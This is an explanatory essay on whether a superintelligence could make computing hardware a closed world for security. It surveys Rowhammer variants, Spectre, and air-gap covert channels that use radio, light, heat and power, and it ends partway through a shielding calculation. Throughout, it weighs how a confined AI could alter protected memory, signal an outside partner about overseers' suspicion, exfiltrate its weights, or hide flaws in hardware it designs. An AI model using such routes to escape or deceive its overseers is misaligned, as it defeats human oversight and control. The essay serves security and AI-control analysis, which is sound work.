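# Whether a superintelligence could make computing hardware a closed world for security

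## The question and the security terms behind it

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a program or chip design has a stated property. Engineers use it where testing is too weak, because a proof covers all possible runs of a program instead of only some. But the proof is about a description of the machine, and the physical machine can do things the description omits. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly all cognitive work, might be able to close this gap between description and machine for hardware it controls. Whether it could, and against whom, matters to anyone who would have to rely on such a machine or monitor it.

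A thought experiment from the debate about AI risk illustrates this gap. A program contains a superintelligence. Someone has proved that the program never writes to one region of memory, and a computer has checked the proof. The proof covers all the other software and all the hardware, down to an accurate factory layout of the transistors. It is based on Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The superintelligence is not allowed to persuade a human to help. The question is whether it can still change the forbidden memory.

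In the thought experiment, the answer is yes, and this does not require breaking mathematics. The proof establishes that *if* the transistors behave in their usual simple way, *then* the region stays untouched. Logic alone cannot establish that the transistors behave that way. In the memory fault known as Rowhammer, for example, rapid repeated access to some cells disturbs the bits in neighbouring cells, so a program could alter the forbidden region without ever issuing a write to it. The implication would still be a theorem, but it would no longer apply to this computer.

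This shows that a valid proof can fail to constrain a real machine, but not that every machine has such an opening. Could a superintelligence with hardware access build a computer for which the proof's assumptions hold? Hardware access here means the power to design, configure, maintain or physically alter the machines on which an AI runs.

### The closed-world assumption

The term "closed world" comes from the logic of databases. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, a report that became a book chapter in 1978, Reiter (1977) asked how a question-answering program should treat facts missing from its records. An airline's database lists the flights that exist. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, people conclude that the flight does not connect those cities, although no entry rules it out.

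Reiter turned this habit into a rule. Let DB be the database and P(c) any simple statement about named things, such as "teacher c teaches student B". Whenever P(c) does not follow from DB, the rule adds the negation of P(c), and questions are answered from the enlarged set. In Reiter's example there are four teachers. The records show that a teaches students A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C; they contain nothing on d. If someone asks who does not teach B, ordinary logic gives no names, because the records hold no negative facts. The closed-world rule gives c and d, as a school secretary would.

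The convention saves a great deal of writing because the negative facts about any subject far outnumber the positive ones, but it assumes complete knowledge. If the school did not know whether a teaches C, the rule would conclude that a does not. The rule can even produce a contradiction. A database that contains only "P(a) or P(b)" proves neither P(a) nor P(b), so the rule adds the negation of both, which contradicts the original entry. Similarly, if an engineer knows that one of two chips is faulty but not which one, the rule would conclude that neither is. Reiter showed that this contradiction never arises in a large class of databases, those whose entries each assert at most one positive statement. Such a database can still be incomplete, and if it is missing a flight, the rule will wrongly conclude that the flight does not exist.

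In security, the closed-world assumption is that anything a model does not list as possible cannot happen. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) discusses it under the heading of closure. One of its examples is an airlock with two doors. The model has four operations, opening and closing each door, and a door opens only while the other is locked. The property to prove, called an invariant, is that the two doors are never open at the same time. If the invariant holds at the start and each operation preserves it, then by induction it holds after any sequence of operations. This reasoning applies to a real airlock only if nothing outside the model, such as a crowbar, can move a door.

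Jaeger and Hardin also use the airlock to show how much can hide inside a listed operation. The proof compares only the states before and after an operation. A malicious developer can therefore write a version of "open door 1" that also opens door 2, waits, and locks it again before finishing. This version passes the proof even though both doors are open for a while.

An unlisted route need not involve exotic physics. Jaeger and Hardin recount a flaw in a standard interface for cryptographic devices, such as those a bank might give its customers. The device encrypts and decrypts messages, and it exports keys only in encrypted form. In a model that treats encrypted messages and encrypted keys as different types, no sequence of requests discloses a key. But inside the device both are unlabeled strings of bits, so a user can export an encrypted key, submit it for decryption as if it were a message,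 and receive the unencrypted key.

If a system has a sound security proof, any successful attack must violate one of the proof's assumptions. Jaeger and Hardin call this a good heuristic for attackers. Böhme (2024) gives a supporting example in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*. Bognar and colleagues examined two small processor architectures whose designers had proved them secure, identified nine assumptions behind the proofs, and demonstrated an attack exploiting each one.

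*Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026), which includes a machine-checked analysis of a privacy protocol, treats two standard cryptographic algorithms as perfect and states that its guarantees do not cover timing, power analysis or other physical leakage. This division of labour is ordinary and reasonable, but it leaves whoever builds and runs the device to make sure the physical assumptions hold. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) traces assumptions of this kind to hardware that "imperfectly implements a mathematical model of computation".

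The physical model is the list of physical behaviours that a security proof assumes the hardware has. Restoration means making the closed-world assumption true of a real piece of hardware, or true within a stated bound. A flight missing from one of Reiter's databases occasionally misleads a passenger, but an opponent may search for a behaviour missing from a physical model, with plenty of time and money. A claim of restoration therefore has to name its attacker in scope, which is the strongest adversary it covers, and specify that adversary's position, tools and time.

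### Air gaps, sandboxes and isolated machines

People who want to contain a program usually use one of three measures, each of which is easy to mistake for a closed world.

- An air gap is the absence of any network link between a computer and other computers. It removes one family of routes and leaves the power cable, the case and the surrounding air as they were.
- A sandbox is a software environment that limits what a program may read, write or call. The idea is old: in 1973 computer scientists already knew how to run an untrustworthy program inside a controlled environment. A sandbox does its work through the processor and the memory, so it is only as good as their behaviour.
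- A physically isolated system adds material barriers, for instance a shielded room, a separate power supply or the removal of loudspeakers and radios. Barriers weaken physical effects, and by how much is a matter for measurement.

All three are things that people build, whereas the closed-world assumption is a claim about a machine and its model together. It holds if the model lists every channel into or out of the machine, and it can be true or false of a machine with any of these measures or with none. An air-gapped computer violates it if the model omits a radio signal that the memory emits. A server on the internet could in principle satisfy it, provided that the model lists the network connection and nothing else gets in or out.

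### Side channels and covert channels

Many of the routes that models omit carry information. A side channel is a physical or timing effect through which a computation unintentionally reveals information. For example, a cryptographic program may take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so anyone who can time it precisely can learn about the key. In *Every Threat Model is Wrong*, Gruss places side channels "one step outside the threat model". A threat model describes the attacks a designer has planned for.

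seL4 is a small operating-system core whose developers wrote about 8,700 lines of code and some 200,000 lines of proof. They proved that it kept information confidential according to a given policy. Böhme recounts that the Spectre attack violated that guarantee four years later. Processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early, and these guesses left small timing differences from which an attacker could infer secrets. The model used in the proof did not include such differences. Böhme attributes nearly all side channels, of which these timing differences are an example, to the gap between a stored program and the process that runs on a machine. The gap exists because the proof works at an abstraction layer, a simplified description such as instructions or logic gates that omits the underlying physics.

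A covert channel is a route not meant for communication that a sender deliberately uses to pass information. The same fluctuation in power consumption can be a side channel or a covert channel, depending on whether someone inside the machine is trying to send information.

The idea goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). A customer gives confidential data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else. The service has to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Even if the system blocks every unauthorised file and message, the owner must still receive a copy of the bill, and a dishonest service can hide data in the amount by charging a cent more for one secret and a cent less for another. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Eliminating it requires the customer to work out the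 bill from published specifications, with the service only able to accept or refuse the job.

Lampson classed the bill among "legitimate channels" because a bill is meant to carry a message. He reserved "covert" for channels that are not meant to carry one, such as a program's effect on system load. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, adds power consumption to the covert channels. Later authors often call the hidden message in the bill covert too. The label makes little difference, since the sender transmits the information deliberately in both cases.

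A service can send a message through the system load Lampson mentioned. It slows the machine slightly to signal a one, and another program watches for the slowdown. The signal is noisy, but suitable coding can get a message through however small the effect, as long as it is not zero. If the receiver reads each signal correctly with probability ½ + ε, where ε = 0 is pure guessing, information theory gives a rate of about 2.9 × ε² bits per signal for small ε. A receiver that is right 51 per cent of the time gets roughly 0.0003 bits per signal. At a thousand signals a second, that adds up to about 25,000 bits a day, or three kilobytes.

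Total isolation would stop all of this, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. The alternative is to enumerate every channel and block each one. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. In his note, he listed the kinds of leak he could think of and, for the sake of argument, took the list as sufficient. He thus made a closed-world assumption of his own in the founding text on confinement. He also named an easier fallback, which is to accept some leakage and bound it. A channel's residual capacity is the number of bits per second that can still pass through it after countermeasures. Much of the case for restoration within a bound depends on how small that capacity can get and what a sender could do with it.

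### What restoration could cover, and for whom

Security engineers commonly divide their aims into confidentiality, integrity and availability. In Böhme's plain wording, an attacker should not be able to read what they shouldn't, write what they shouldn't, or disturb the service of others. For restoration a slightly different division is more useful:

- **Nothing leaks out.** No information leaves the machine except by the listed routes. This is confidentiality, extended to information that the program inside wants to release.
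- **Nothing leaks in.** The program learns nothing about its surroundings except by the listed routes. The usual trio has no separate heading for this, because few people have needed to keep a program ignorant of the room it is in.
- **Nothing alters the computation.** No unlisted influence changes the machine's state. This is integrity, and it is the property at stake in the thought experiment about forbidden memory.

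A machine can have one of these properties and lack another. Spectre let secrets leak from seL4 without changing any stored results, and a disturbed memory cell can corrupt a computation without leaking any secrets. Availability is also separate, because an overseer who can cut the power has some control over the machine even if all three properties are perfect.

It also matters who secures the hardware and for whose benefit. An AI protecting its own hardware from outsiders would want the machine sealed, would know what its own computation was doing, and could rearrange its work to keep a secret in. An AI might instead build hardware to contain another AI of comparable ability, which could look for gaps from inside. The people relying on the hardware would also have to ask whether the builder wanted it to be secure. Böhme cites Ken Thompson's demonstration that a compiler, the program that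 turns source code into runnable software, can plant a hidden flaw in what it compiles, including new copies of itself, while its published source looks clean. An AI that designs chips for people who cannot follow the design would have a similar opportunity to hide a flaw.

In the remaining arrangement, people use AI tools to secure the hardware an AI runs on, and early versions of these tools exist. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a system that starts from a catalogue of known hardware weaknesses, matches them to a chip's design, and writes formal properties for a verification tool to check. On three sets of benchmark designs, it reliably found vulnerabilities with little human help. The system can produce a longer list of checks in less time. But it works from design documents and a description of the chip's logic, so it does not check the physics beneath that logic.

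The same limit on leakage can be good enough in one of these arrangements and useless in another. Suppose shielding leaves a machine able to leak at most one bit a day through its radio emissions. An AI guarding a 256-bit encryption key against eavesdroppers can tolerate this by changing the key every day, so that an eavesdropper gets at most one bit of each key.

The same machine might instead hold an AI that wants to signal to a partner outside. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a strategic sender will use whatever capacity remains to send the most damaging fact available, and that one bit may be enough. An ordinary program has no reason to leak that fact rather than any other part of its data, but the AI could use its daily bit to tell the partner whether the overseers have become suspicious. The argument applies only if both sides understand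 which question the bit answers, and an ordinary cap on capacity still works where the harm is spread over many bits. A designer who has shown only that the leak is small has not ruled out harm to the overseers, because the two sides may share that understanding and one bit may be enough to do the damage.

For people who rely on AI tools, the doubt begins earlier, with the measurement. Their figure of one bit a day covers only the emissions that they and their tools thought to measure. If the AI on the machine knows of another emission, the figure leaves that channel out.

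## How physical effects defeat a proof about a computer

A security proof about a computer involves a model M, a physical machine P and a property S, such as "nothing changes this region of memory". Let B(M) be the set of behaviours that the model allows, and B(P) the set of behaviours that the machine can show. S is the set of behaviours in which the region stays unchanged.

The proof establishes that B(M) ⊆ S, meaning that every behaviour of the model M is in the set S of acceptable behaviours. People who rely on the physical machine P want to know that B(P) ⊆ S. To conclude this from the proof, they also need the closed-world assumption, B(P) ⊆ B(M), which means that the machine does nothing the model leaves out. A computer can check that B(M) ⊆ S because M and S are mathematical objects, but P is a physical object, so support for B(P) ⊆ B(M) has to come from measurement and engineering.

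A machine can still be secure when B(P) ⊆ B(M) fails, because the behaviour missing from the model may be harmless. For example, chips warm up under load, which few models include, but the warming usually leaves the forbidden region unchanged. However, the proof no longer gives any reason to expect the missing behaviour to be harmless.

A real machine can leak a secret even if it does only what its model allows. Suppose the model allows a program to output a 0 or a 1 at random, whatever the secret bit is. A machine whose output always equals the secret bit stays within the model but reveals the secret. Confidentiality therefore requires a stronger condition: two runs that differ only in the secret must look the same to an observer. The model also has to include everything the observer can measure.

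### What each layer leaves out

Engineers describe a computer at several levels, and a proof usually covers only some of them. Böhme finds gaps well above the hardware, including one between a specification and the code that implements it. For example, cryptographers regard SHA-3, a standard method for condensing data into a short fingerprint, as very strong. But its most widely used implementation contained a programming error that let an attacker defeat the method and run code on the victim's machine.

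Compiling the source code can also leave secrets exposed. Programmers often wipe a secret key from memory by overwriting it with zeros. If nothing reads those zeros later, the compiler may remove the write to save time. The program still has the same meaning under the rules of the programming language, but the key stays in memory. Proofs that a compiler is correct can fail to rule out such leaks because they cover the state of the program but not that of the underlying machine.

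The compiled program consists of instructions, and the instruction set is the official description of what each one does. When the researcher Domas searched for instructions that x86 processors (the family in most PCs and servers) accept, he found some previously unknown ones. The instruction set also omits the microarchitecture, the arrangement of caches, queues and prediction circuits that a particular chip uses to carry out instructions. A flaw at this level, Zenbleed, let a program on an AMD Zen 2 processor read other programs' data from inside a sandbox.

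Logic gates lie below the microarchitecture, and transistors and memory cells lie below the gates. A gate-level description treats every signal as exactly 0 or 1. It omits voltage, charge, heat and the distance between memory cells, even though cells that hold data for unrelated programs may be close enough to affect each other.

### Rowhammer and its successors

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit in a grid of cells, as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. To read from a row, the memory controller raises the voltage on a wire called the wordline, which connects the row's cells to vertical wires called bitlines. The charge leaks away, so the controller refreshes every row at fixed intervals, typically 64 milliseconds in early-2010s memory.

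Each time a wordline switches on and off, it slightly disturbs the rows beside it, and some of their cells lose charge faster. One such disturbance has no lasting effect, but if a program repeats it enough times between two refreshes, a weak cell loses so much charge that its bit flips, and the next refresh writes the wrong value back.

Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, were the first to demonstrate publicly that ordinary memory had this fault. They tested 129 modules from the three major manufacturers and caused errors in 110, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. In the most vulnerable, 139,000 reads were enough to cause an error. A row can open and close about every 50 nanoseconds, so this takes about seven milliseconds, well within the refresh interval. A short program without special privileges flipped bits on ordinary Intel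 and AMD machines. A control program that kept reading a single address, which leaves the row open instead of repeatedly opening and closing it, flipped none.

These errors break two rules that models of memory normally include, that reading changes nothing and that writing changes only the chosen address. Kim and colleagues measured the effect but were not certain what caused it. They suggested three mechanisms, including electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring wordlines. Intel already knew about the problem, since it had filed patent applications on "row hammer" in 2012.

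Kim and colleagues also proposed a defence in which each opening of a row has a small probability p of triggering a refresh of its neighbours. An attacker who needs N openings succeeds only if none of them triggers a refresh, which has probability (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001 and N = 139,000, that is about 10⁻⁶⁰. But *ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) reports that bits in chips from 2018–2020 can flip after a tenth as many openings. With N = 13,900, the probability rises to about one in a million, and a program that hammers continuously would succeed in about a minute on average. Raising p to 0.01 restores the margin but requires ten times as many extra refreshes.

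*Retrospective* (2023), which looks back at the 2014 work, reports that the industry changed both memory controllers and DRAM standards in response. The main defence, Target Row Refresh, detects rows that are opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers learned to hide the important accesses among many others.

DDR5, a newer generation of memory, has a better version of this defence. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how it behaves and flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 devices they tested. On a production machine with default settings, they gained full administrator control in as little as 109 seconds. According to SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security*, all 15 devices came from SK Hynix, so the attack may not work on other makers' memory. AMD responded with firmware updates for client machines. Tripling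 the refresh rate also stopped the attack but reduced performance by 8.4 per cent. *CVE-2025-6202* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers modules made from 2021 to 2024, many of which will stay in use for years.

A more thorough remedy is to count how often each row is opened. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes PRAC, an approved standard for doing this that Google helped define for upcoming memory. Current DDR5 systems do not support it. Google adds that designers never meant existing error correction to be a security measure.

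GPUs, the processors that run most large AI models, have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA GPUs. The attack reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80 per cent. NVIDIA recommended switching on error correction. On its workstation GPUs, error correction can repair one flipped bit in a 16-byte block, but if two bits flip, it can only detect the error.

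A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame this defence. With error correction off, the attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At these rates some blocks collect more than one flip, and the attack caused 387 double flips and two triple flips, which error correction can miss entirely. With error correction on, one of the GPUs had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error disabled it until it was reset. An unprivileged program could still gain administrator control, partly because the GPU kept running for about ten milliseconds after it detected an error.

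The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA learned of the attack in April 2026 and issued a security notice on 21 August. The attack has no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, told its security contacts that Rowhammer is a general class of DRAM attacks and is not specific to NVIDIA.

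All these attacks work through nearby rows, but adding "opening a row disturbs its neighbours" to the physical model would still leave it incomplete. Yüksel and colleagues found that opening a row also changes the voltage on the bitlines, which run through several blocks of the chip, and that this disturbs cells in as many as 3,072 rows. Refreshing only the nearest rows does not protect the distant ones. The effect appeared in chips from all three major manufacturers.

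Normal refreshing still prevents these bit flips in most chips. In one module, however, bits flipped after 63.6 milliseconds, just inside the 64-millisecond refresh interval. The first flip also comes up to five times sooner in newer chips than in older ones. The simplest countermeasure for future chips, a higher refresh rate, would reduce memory throughput by 42 per cent. Refreshing only the vulnerable rows would avoid about 70 per cent of that loss.

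Models of known faults are also still improving. *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model* (2026) finds that the models available to computer architects oversimplify how access patterns, timing and stored data affect errors. Its replacement reproduces how many times a memory row must be opened before the first bit flips, and the researchers validated it on 24 DDR4 modules and a stack of high-bandwidth memory. The new model describes known kinds of disturbance more accurately, but engineers cannot use it to determine whether there are other kinds.

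### Spectre and the limits of timing models

Spectre, the attack that violated seL4's proved guarantee, exploits the way a processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, leaving the program's official state as if those instructions had never run. But they may have loaded data into the cache, a fast memory, and which data they loaded can depend on a secret. Cached data takes less time to read, so an attacker who measures access times can infer the secret. The model used in the proof leaves out these timing differences, so two runs with different secrets are identical in it even though an attacker can tell them apart.

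Böhme explains why it is difficult for a verifier to add time to the model. A rule against secret-dependent speculation would deal with Spectre, but Meltdown, a related attack, calls for a separate rule for the cache. Together, the two rules would cover only some of the optimisations that depend on secrets, and chip designers keep adding new ones.

Intel says that side channels "can't be eliminated" and that it will provide mitigations as people discover them, according to Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2023) in *Core slicing*. The researchers attribute this to complexity, arguing that after more than a decade of optimisation it is practically impossible to reason about what separates two programs on the same processor core. Intel built protected memory areas, called enclaves, to keep data secret even from whoever administers the machine. But an attack called Foreshadow could read an enclave's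 entire memory and the key that the processor uses to prove its enclaves are genuine.

Many optimisations make some cases faster than others, so running time depends on the data. A chip could avoid this by making every operation take as long as its worst case, but few customers would accept the slowdown.

Intel's statement is best read as a judgement about fast, general-purpose processors that strangers share, not as a law of physics. Zhou and colleagues propose giving each customer whole cores, which removes the leaks that arise from sharing a core. Leaks between cores remain, as do physical leaks such as radio emissions. An AI that designed its own hardware could give up more speed and sharing than a chip maker can, so it would have fewer channels to model.

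### How much the attacks require

A sceptical reply in the debate about AI risk is that attacks like Rowhammer succeed only under conditions that a careful designer can deny:

- The attacker knows the exact hardware and software, and which bits to flip.
- The target runs the attacker's code.
- That code gets minutes to days of uninterrupted time.
- The target does not find and repair memory errors quickly enough.
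- The random damage does not crash the target first.
- No separate computers compare and vote on their results.

A satellite controller that runs fixed code from read-only memory and accepts only authenticated messages meets hardly any of these conditions. By 2022, eight years after the first demonstration, researchers had published dozens of attacks, but sceptics knew of none outside the laboratory. They think the attacker's intelligence matters little, because an attack can hardly succeed unless the target meets the conditions.

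This argument is strong for outside attackers, and an AI that wanted to protect its own hardware could use the list as design rules. The argument is weaker when the attacker is the AI on the machine.

An AI that writes and executes programs on its own machine automatically meets the requirement that the target run the attacker's code. An AI that only produces text may not, because fixed software decides which memory the computation reads and in what order. Lin and colleagues assume an attacker without privileges who can launch programs on the GPU. A text-only model cannot do this directly, but it might be able to through a software bug. In *SoK*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) sketch an attack in which a crafted input to an AI system triggers a fault in a software library, which then causes the repeated memory accesses. They argue more generally that combining weaknesses at different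 layers reduces what each attack needs by itself. Hammering can also come from outside the main processor. *Thunderhammer* (2025) concerns bit flips caused by devices attached through an expansion slot or a USB-C port.

Outsiders have difficulty learning enough about the target. Google accepts that an attacker needs to understand the particular memory system in detail, and its partners built special test equipment to gain that understanding. An AI that designs or maintains its hardware would have the documentation. Even without it, a program running on the hardware can learn a good deal, as in the GPU experiments, where the attackers infer the layout of memory by timing their own accesses.

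Hammering attacks have become faster. Phoenix needed less than two minutes at best. For GPUs, 송 (2026), in *엔비디아 워크스테이션 GPU, ECC 뚫려 루트 권한까지…GPUThor 공격 공개*, reports that the time needed to gain administrator control fell from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes. The shorter time probably applies with error correction off, since uncorrectable errors came only about once an hour with it on. An AI whose normal work keeps the hardware busy for weeks has plenty of time either way, but an overseer may detect the attack by looking for the unusual memory traffic that hammering requires.

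The sceptics' points about repair and crashes are stronger. A system with little memory can check all of it very often and fix single errors before a second one occurs in the same block. Checking a GPU's much larger memory takes longer and competes with the AI's own work. Error correction also acts as an alarm. In the GPU experiments, double flips, which error correction detects, outnumbered triple flips by 387 to 2, so an AI that hammered blindly would probably cause many recorded failures before it changed data undetected. An NVIDIA GPU can flag itself as defective after only nine uncorrectable errors in one memory bank. The alarm can still come too late, because a program can exploit the ten milliseconds before the GPU stops.

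None of these experiments attacked separate computers that vote on their results, so that condition stands.

The lack of known attacks through physical effects outside the laboratory is weak evidence that a confined AI would not use them. Criminals have little reason to attack memory cells because they have easier methods, such as tricking someone into installing malware. If engineers have proved the software correct and cut the network connection, the AI has lost those easier methods, and physical effects may be its most promising remaining option.

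## What an air-gapped computer still gives off

An air-gapped computer still draws power, and the current changes with the work it does. These changes reach the outside as radio waves, magnetic fields, light, sound and heat. A program can use them as a covert channel by varying the computer's work.

In another, more extreme thought experiment from the debate about AI risk, engineers strip a computer of its wireless chip, USB ports, lights, loudspeakers and hard disk, leaving only the processor, the memory and a minimal motherboard. Experiments on ordinary PCs suggest that a superintelligence inside could still send a message out if a suitable receiver were close enough.

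### Why computation radiates

A computer represents bits as voltages. When a wire switches from 0 to 1, a brief current charges it, and when it switches back, the charge flows out. A changing current in any conductor, even one not designed as an antenna, produces electromagnetic waves. A wire radiates best when its length is a sizeable fraction of the wavelength. At 900 megahertz, a mobile-phone frequency, a quarter of a wavelength is about 8 centimetres, which is similar to the length of the wires between a PC's processor and its memory.

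Designers can reduce this radiation. A video cable, for example, sends each signal down a pair of wires with opposite voltages, so that the two fields nearly cancel, but the remaining field still depends on the data.

The supply current also varies with the workload. Xiao, Feng and Han report in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* that a consumer GPU draws between 8 and 38 amperes. A current I in a long straight wire produces a magnetic field B = μ₀I/(2πr) at distance r, where μ₀ is a constant. For 30 amperes at 10 centimetres, this gives 60 microtesla, about as strong as the Earth's field. The fields that Xiao and colleagues recorded were only a few microtesla, probably because the current returns through a neighbouring wire and cancels most of the field. But their sensor, which costs about three dollars, can detect changes a thousand times smaller.

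Other parts of the machine respond to the same fluctuations. A power light on the same supply line dims slightly when the processor works harder. Coils and capacitors vibrate, sometimes audibly, and fans speed up as the chips get warmer. Nearly all the electrical power leaves the machine as heat.

### Radio from memory and video cables

In their 2015 paper *GSMem*, Guri, Kachlon and colleagues showed that a PC without radio hardware could transmit at mobile-phone frequencies. Their program accessed memory in a chosen rhythm, which made the memory wiring act as an antenna. Using several memory channels at once strengthened the signal. A standard phone picked it up at 1 to 5.5 metres after the researchers altered the firmware of its radio chip. CIO's *New malware turns your computer into a cellular antenna* reports that this phone was a nine-year-old Motorola. A dedicated receiver extended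 the range to over 30 metres.

Later comparisons list different speeds for GSMem, with 2 bits per second in Xiao and colleagues and 1,000 in *TrojPix*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues. The two figures probably refer to different receivers. Even at 2 bits per second, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about two minutes. BleepingComputer describes RAMBO, a 2024 attack that also uses radio signals from a computer's memory and reaches 1,000 bits per second within 3 metres.

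Video cables are longer than memory wiring and make better antennas. In *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) shaped the cables' emissions to match LoRa, a radio standard for low-power sensors, so that commercial LoRa equipment could receive them. They achieved either a range of 87.5 metres or a rate of 21.6 kilobits per second. Many areas already have LoRa equipment, so an attacker might not have to install a receiver.

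Zhang and colleagues hid their signal in a normal picture. The cable carries each colour value of a pixel as a ten-bit pattern, so a tiny change of colour can change how often the voltage switches and therefore how strongly the cable radiates. Changing only the lowest bit of the blue value produced a detectable difference. None of 50 volunteers noticed a change on the screen, and the program needed no special privileges.

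The highest rate was 8.1 megabits per second at 20 metres. Separately, the researchers recovered one complete data packet at 208 metres outdoors. A 10-megabyte file took 41.6 seconds to transfer at 10 metres, or about 2 megabits per second. A concrete wall 30 centimetres thick lowered the share of correctly received bits by less than one percentage point.

At 8.1 megabits per second, an AI with a terabyte of weights (the numbers that define a trained model) could transmit all of them in about eleven days. At 133 bits per second, the best rate that Xiao and colleagues achieved with a GPU's magnetic field, the same transfer would take about 1,900 years. The faster channel is easier to remove because AI servers usually run without monitors.

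### Keys from a power light

The emissions can also reveal a secret that no program on the machine is trying to send. In *Video-Based Cryptanalysis*, Nassi, Iluz and colleagues recovered a 378-bit key from a Samsung Galaxy S8 phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers. The phone and the speakers shared a USB hub, so changes in the phone's power consumption slightly altered the brightness of the light.

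A phone camera records about 60 frames per second, which is far too slow to follow cryptographic calculations, but it reads each frame row by row. The researchers zoomed in until the light filled the frame, so that each row became a separate measurement, giving about 60,000 per second. The brightness showed when each cryptographic operation began and ended, and a known flaw in the encryption software made it possible to work out the key from those times.

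In a second experiment, researchers recovered a 256-bit key from a smart card by filming the card reader's power LED with a security camera 16 metres away. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Hackers can steal cryptographic keys by video-recording power LEDs 60 feet away*, the room lights had to be off and the reader had to repeat the operation for 65 minutes, an average of about four bits of the key per minute.

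Nassi and colleagues say that the underlying vulnerability is in the encryption software and that the best defence is to update it. Samsung says its devices do not use the algorithm that the phone attack targeted. Manufacturers can also add a capacitor to smooth the current to the light, and owners can cover the light with opaque tape. An AI in charge of its own hardware could easily do all of this once it knew the light was a problem.

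GPUs leak information about the AI models they run. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted model parameters by measuring radiation close to the GPU's Tensor Cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. In a more exploratory test with language models, they found that the radiation still leaked information 1 metre away, through glass.

### Rates, distances and receivers

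The slowest channels use heat and sound. In BitWhisper, a computer signals to its neighbour by warming up and cooling down. In Fansmitter, a program varies the noise of a cooling fan. In PowerHammer, a program varies the current the computer draws from the mains. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) compares several such channels and adds one in which a program switches the power state of USB devices, and an observer reads the message from a phone's charging indicator or a mouse's light.

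| Demonstration | Physical quantity | Rate | Distance | Receiver | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSMem, Guri and colleagues | Radio from memory wiring | 2 or 1,000 bit/s | 1–5.5 m with a phone, over 30 m with a dedicated receiver | Altered phone or dedicated receiver | Shielded room, no phones nearby |
| RAMBO, BleepingComputer | Radio from memory | Up to 1,000 bit/s | 3 m at the fastest rate | Radio receiver | Shielded room |
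| TEMPEST-LoRa, Sun and colleagues | Radio from a video cable | Up to 21.6 kbit/s | Up to 87.5 m, not at the top rate | Commercial LoRa equipment | Optical video link |
| TrojPix, Zhang and colleagues | Radio from a video cable | 8.1 Mbit/s at 20 m | 208 m for one packet | Software radio, directional antenna | Optical video link |
| MagWhisper, Xiao and colleagues | Magnetic field of GPU supply current | 133 bit/s | 10 cm | Three-dollar magnetic sensor | Distance, thick magnetic shielding |
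| MagWhisper, Xiao and colleagues | Radio from GPU memory | 133 bit/s | 14 m | Software radio, directional antenna | Shielded room |
| Phone key, Nassi and colleagues | Light from speakers' power LED | One 378-bit key | Close range | Phone camera | Updated encryption software, covered light |
| Smart-card key, Nassi and colleagues | Light from card reader's power LED | One 256-bit key in 65 minutes | 16 m | Security camera | Updated encryption software, covered light |
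| Kraken, Horvath and colleagues | Radio from a GPU | No message rate (side channel) | 1 m, through glass | Electromagnetic probe | Distance, shielding |
| SPECTER, Choi and colleagues | USB charging state or device light | 0.2–1 bit/s | Cable or line of sight | Phone, camera or observer | Monitoring of USB power events |
| BitWhisper | Heat | 1–8 bits per hour | 0.4 m | Temperature sensor in a nearby computer | Space between machines |
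| Fansmitter | Fan noise | 0.25 bit/s | 1 m | Microphone | Fixed fan speed |
| PowerHammer | Mains current | 10 or 1,000 bit/s | 2 m at the faster rate | Current sensor on the power line | Power-line filter |

All of these demonstrations need a receiver nearby, and the covert channels also need the attacker's code already running on the machine. Choi and colleagues list infected removable media, supply-chain tampering and help from insiders as ways to get it there. Together, these two requirements protect an ordinary air-gapped computer quite well. As with Rowhammer, a confined AI that can write and run programs already meets the second requirement.

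The AI still needs something outside to receive the message and act on it. Most of the receivers in the table work only if an accomplice has placed them there, altered their software or taken control of them. Overseers can therefore gain a lot from controlling the surroundings, for example by keeping phones, cameras and unknown electronics out of the building. This is less effective against signals that ordinary equipment beyond the fence can pick up, as in the LoRa experiment.

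### How much shielding can achieve

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that a noisy channel has a maximum rate of reliable communication. For a channel with Gaussian noise, whose random values follow a bell curve, the maximum is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S and N are the signal and noise power at the receiver. No code can reliably send data faster than C, so the limit also applies to a superintelligence.

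Suppose a computer leaks a signal with a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and ten times the power of the noise. The channel's capacity is 1,000 × log₂(11), or about 3,460 bits per second. Engineers then add 100 decibels of shielding, which divides the signal power by ten billion, a factor of ten for every 10 decibels. The noise at the receiver stays the same because it comes from elsewhere, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 10 to 10⁻⁹.

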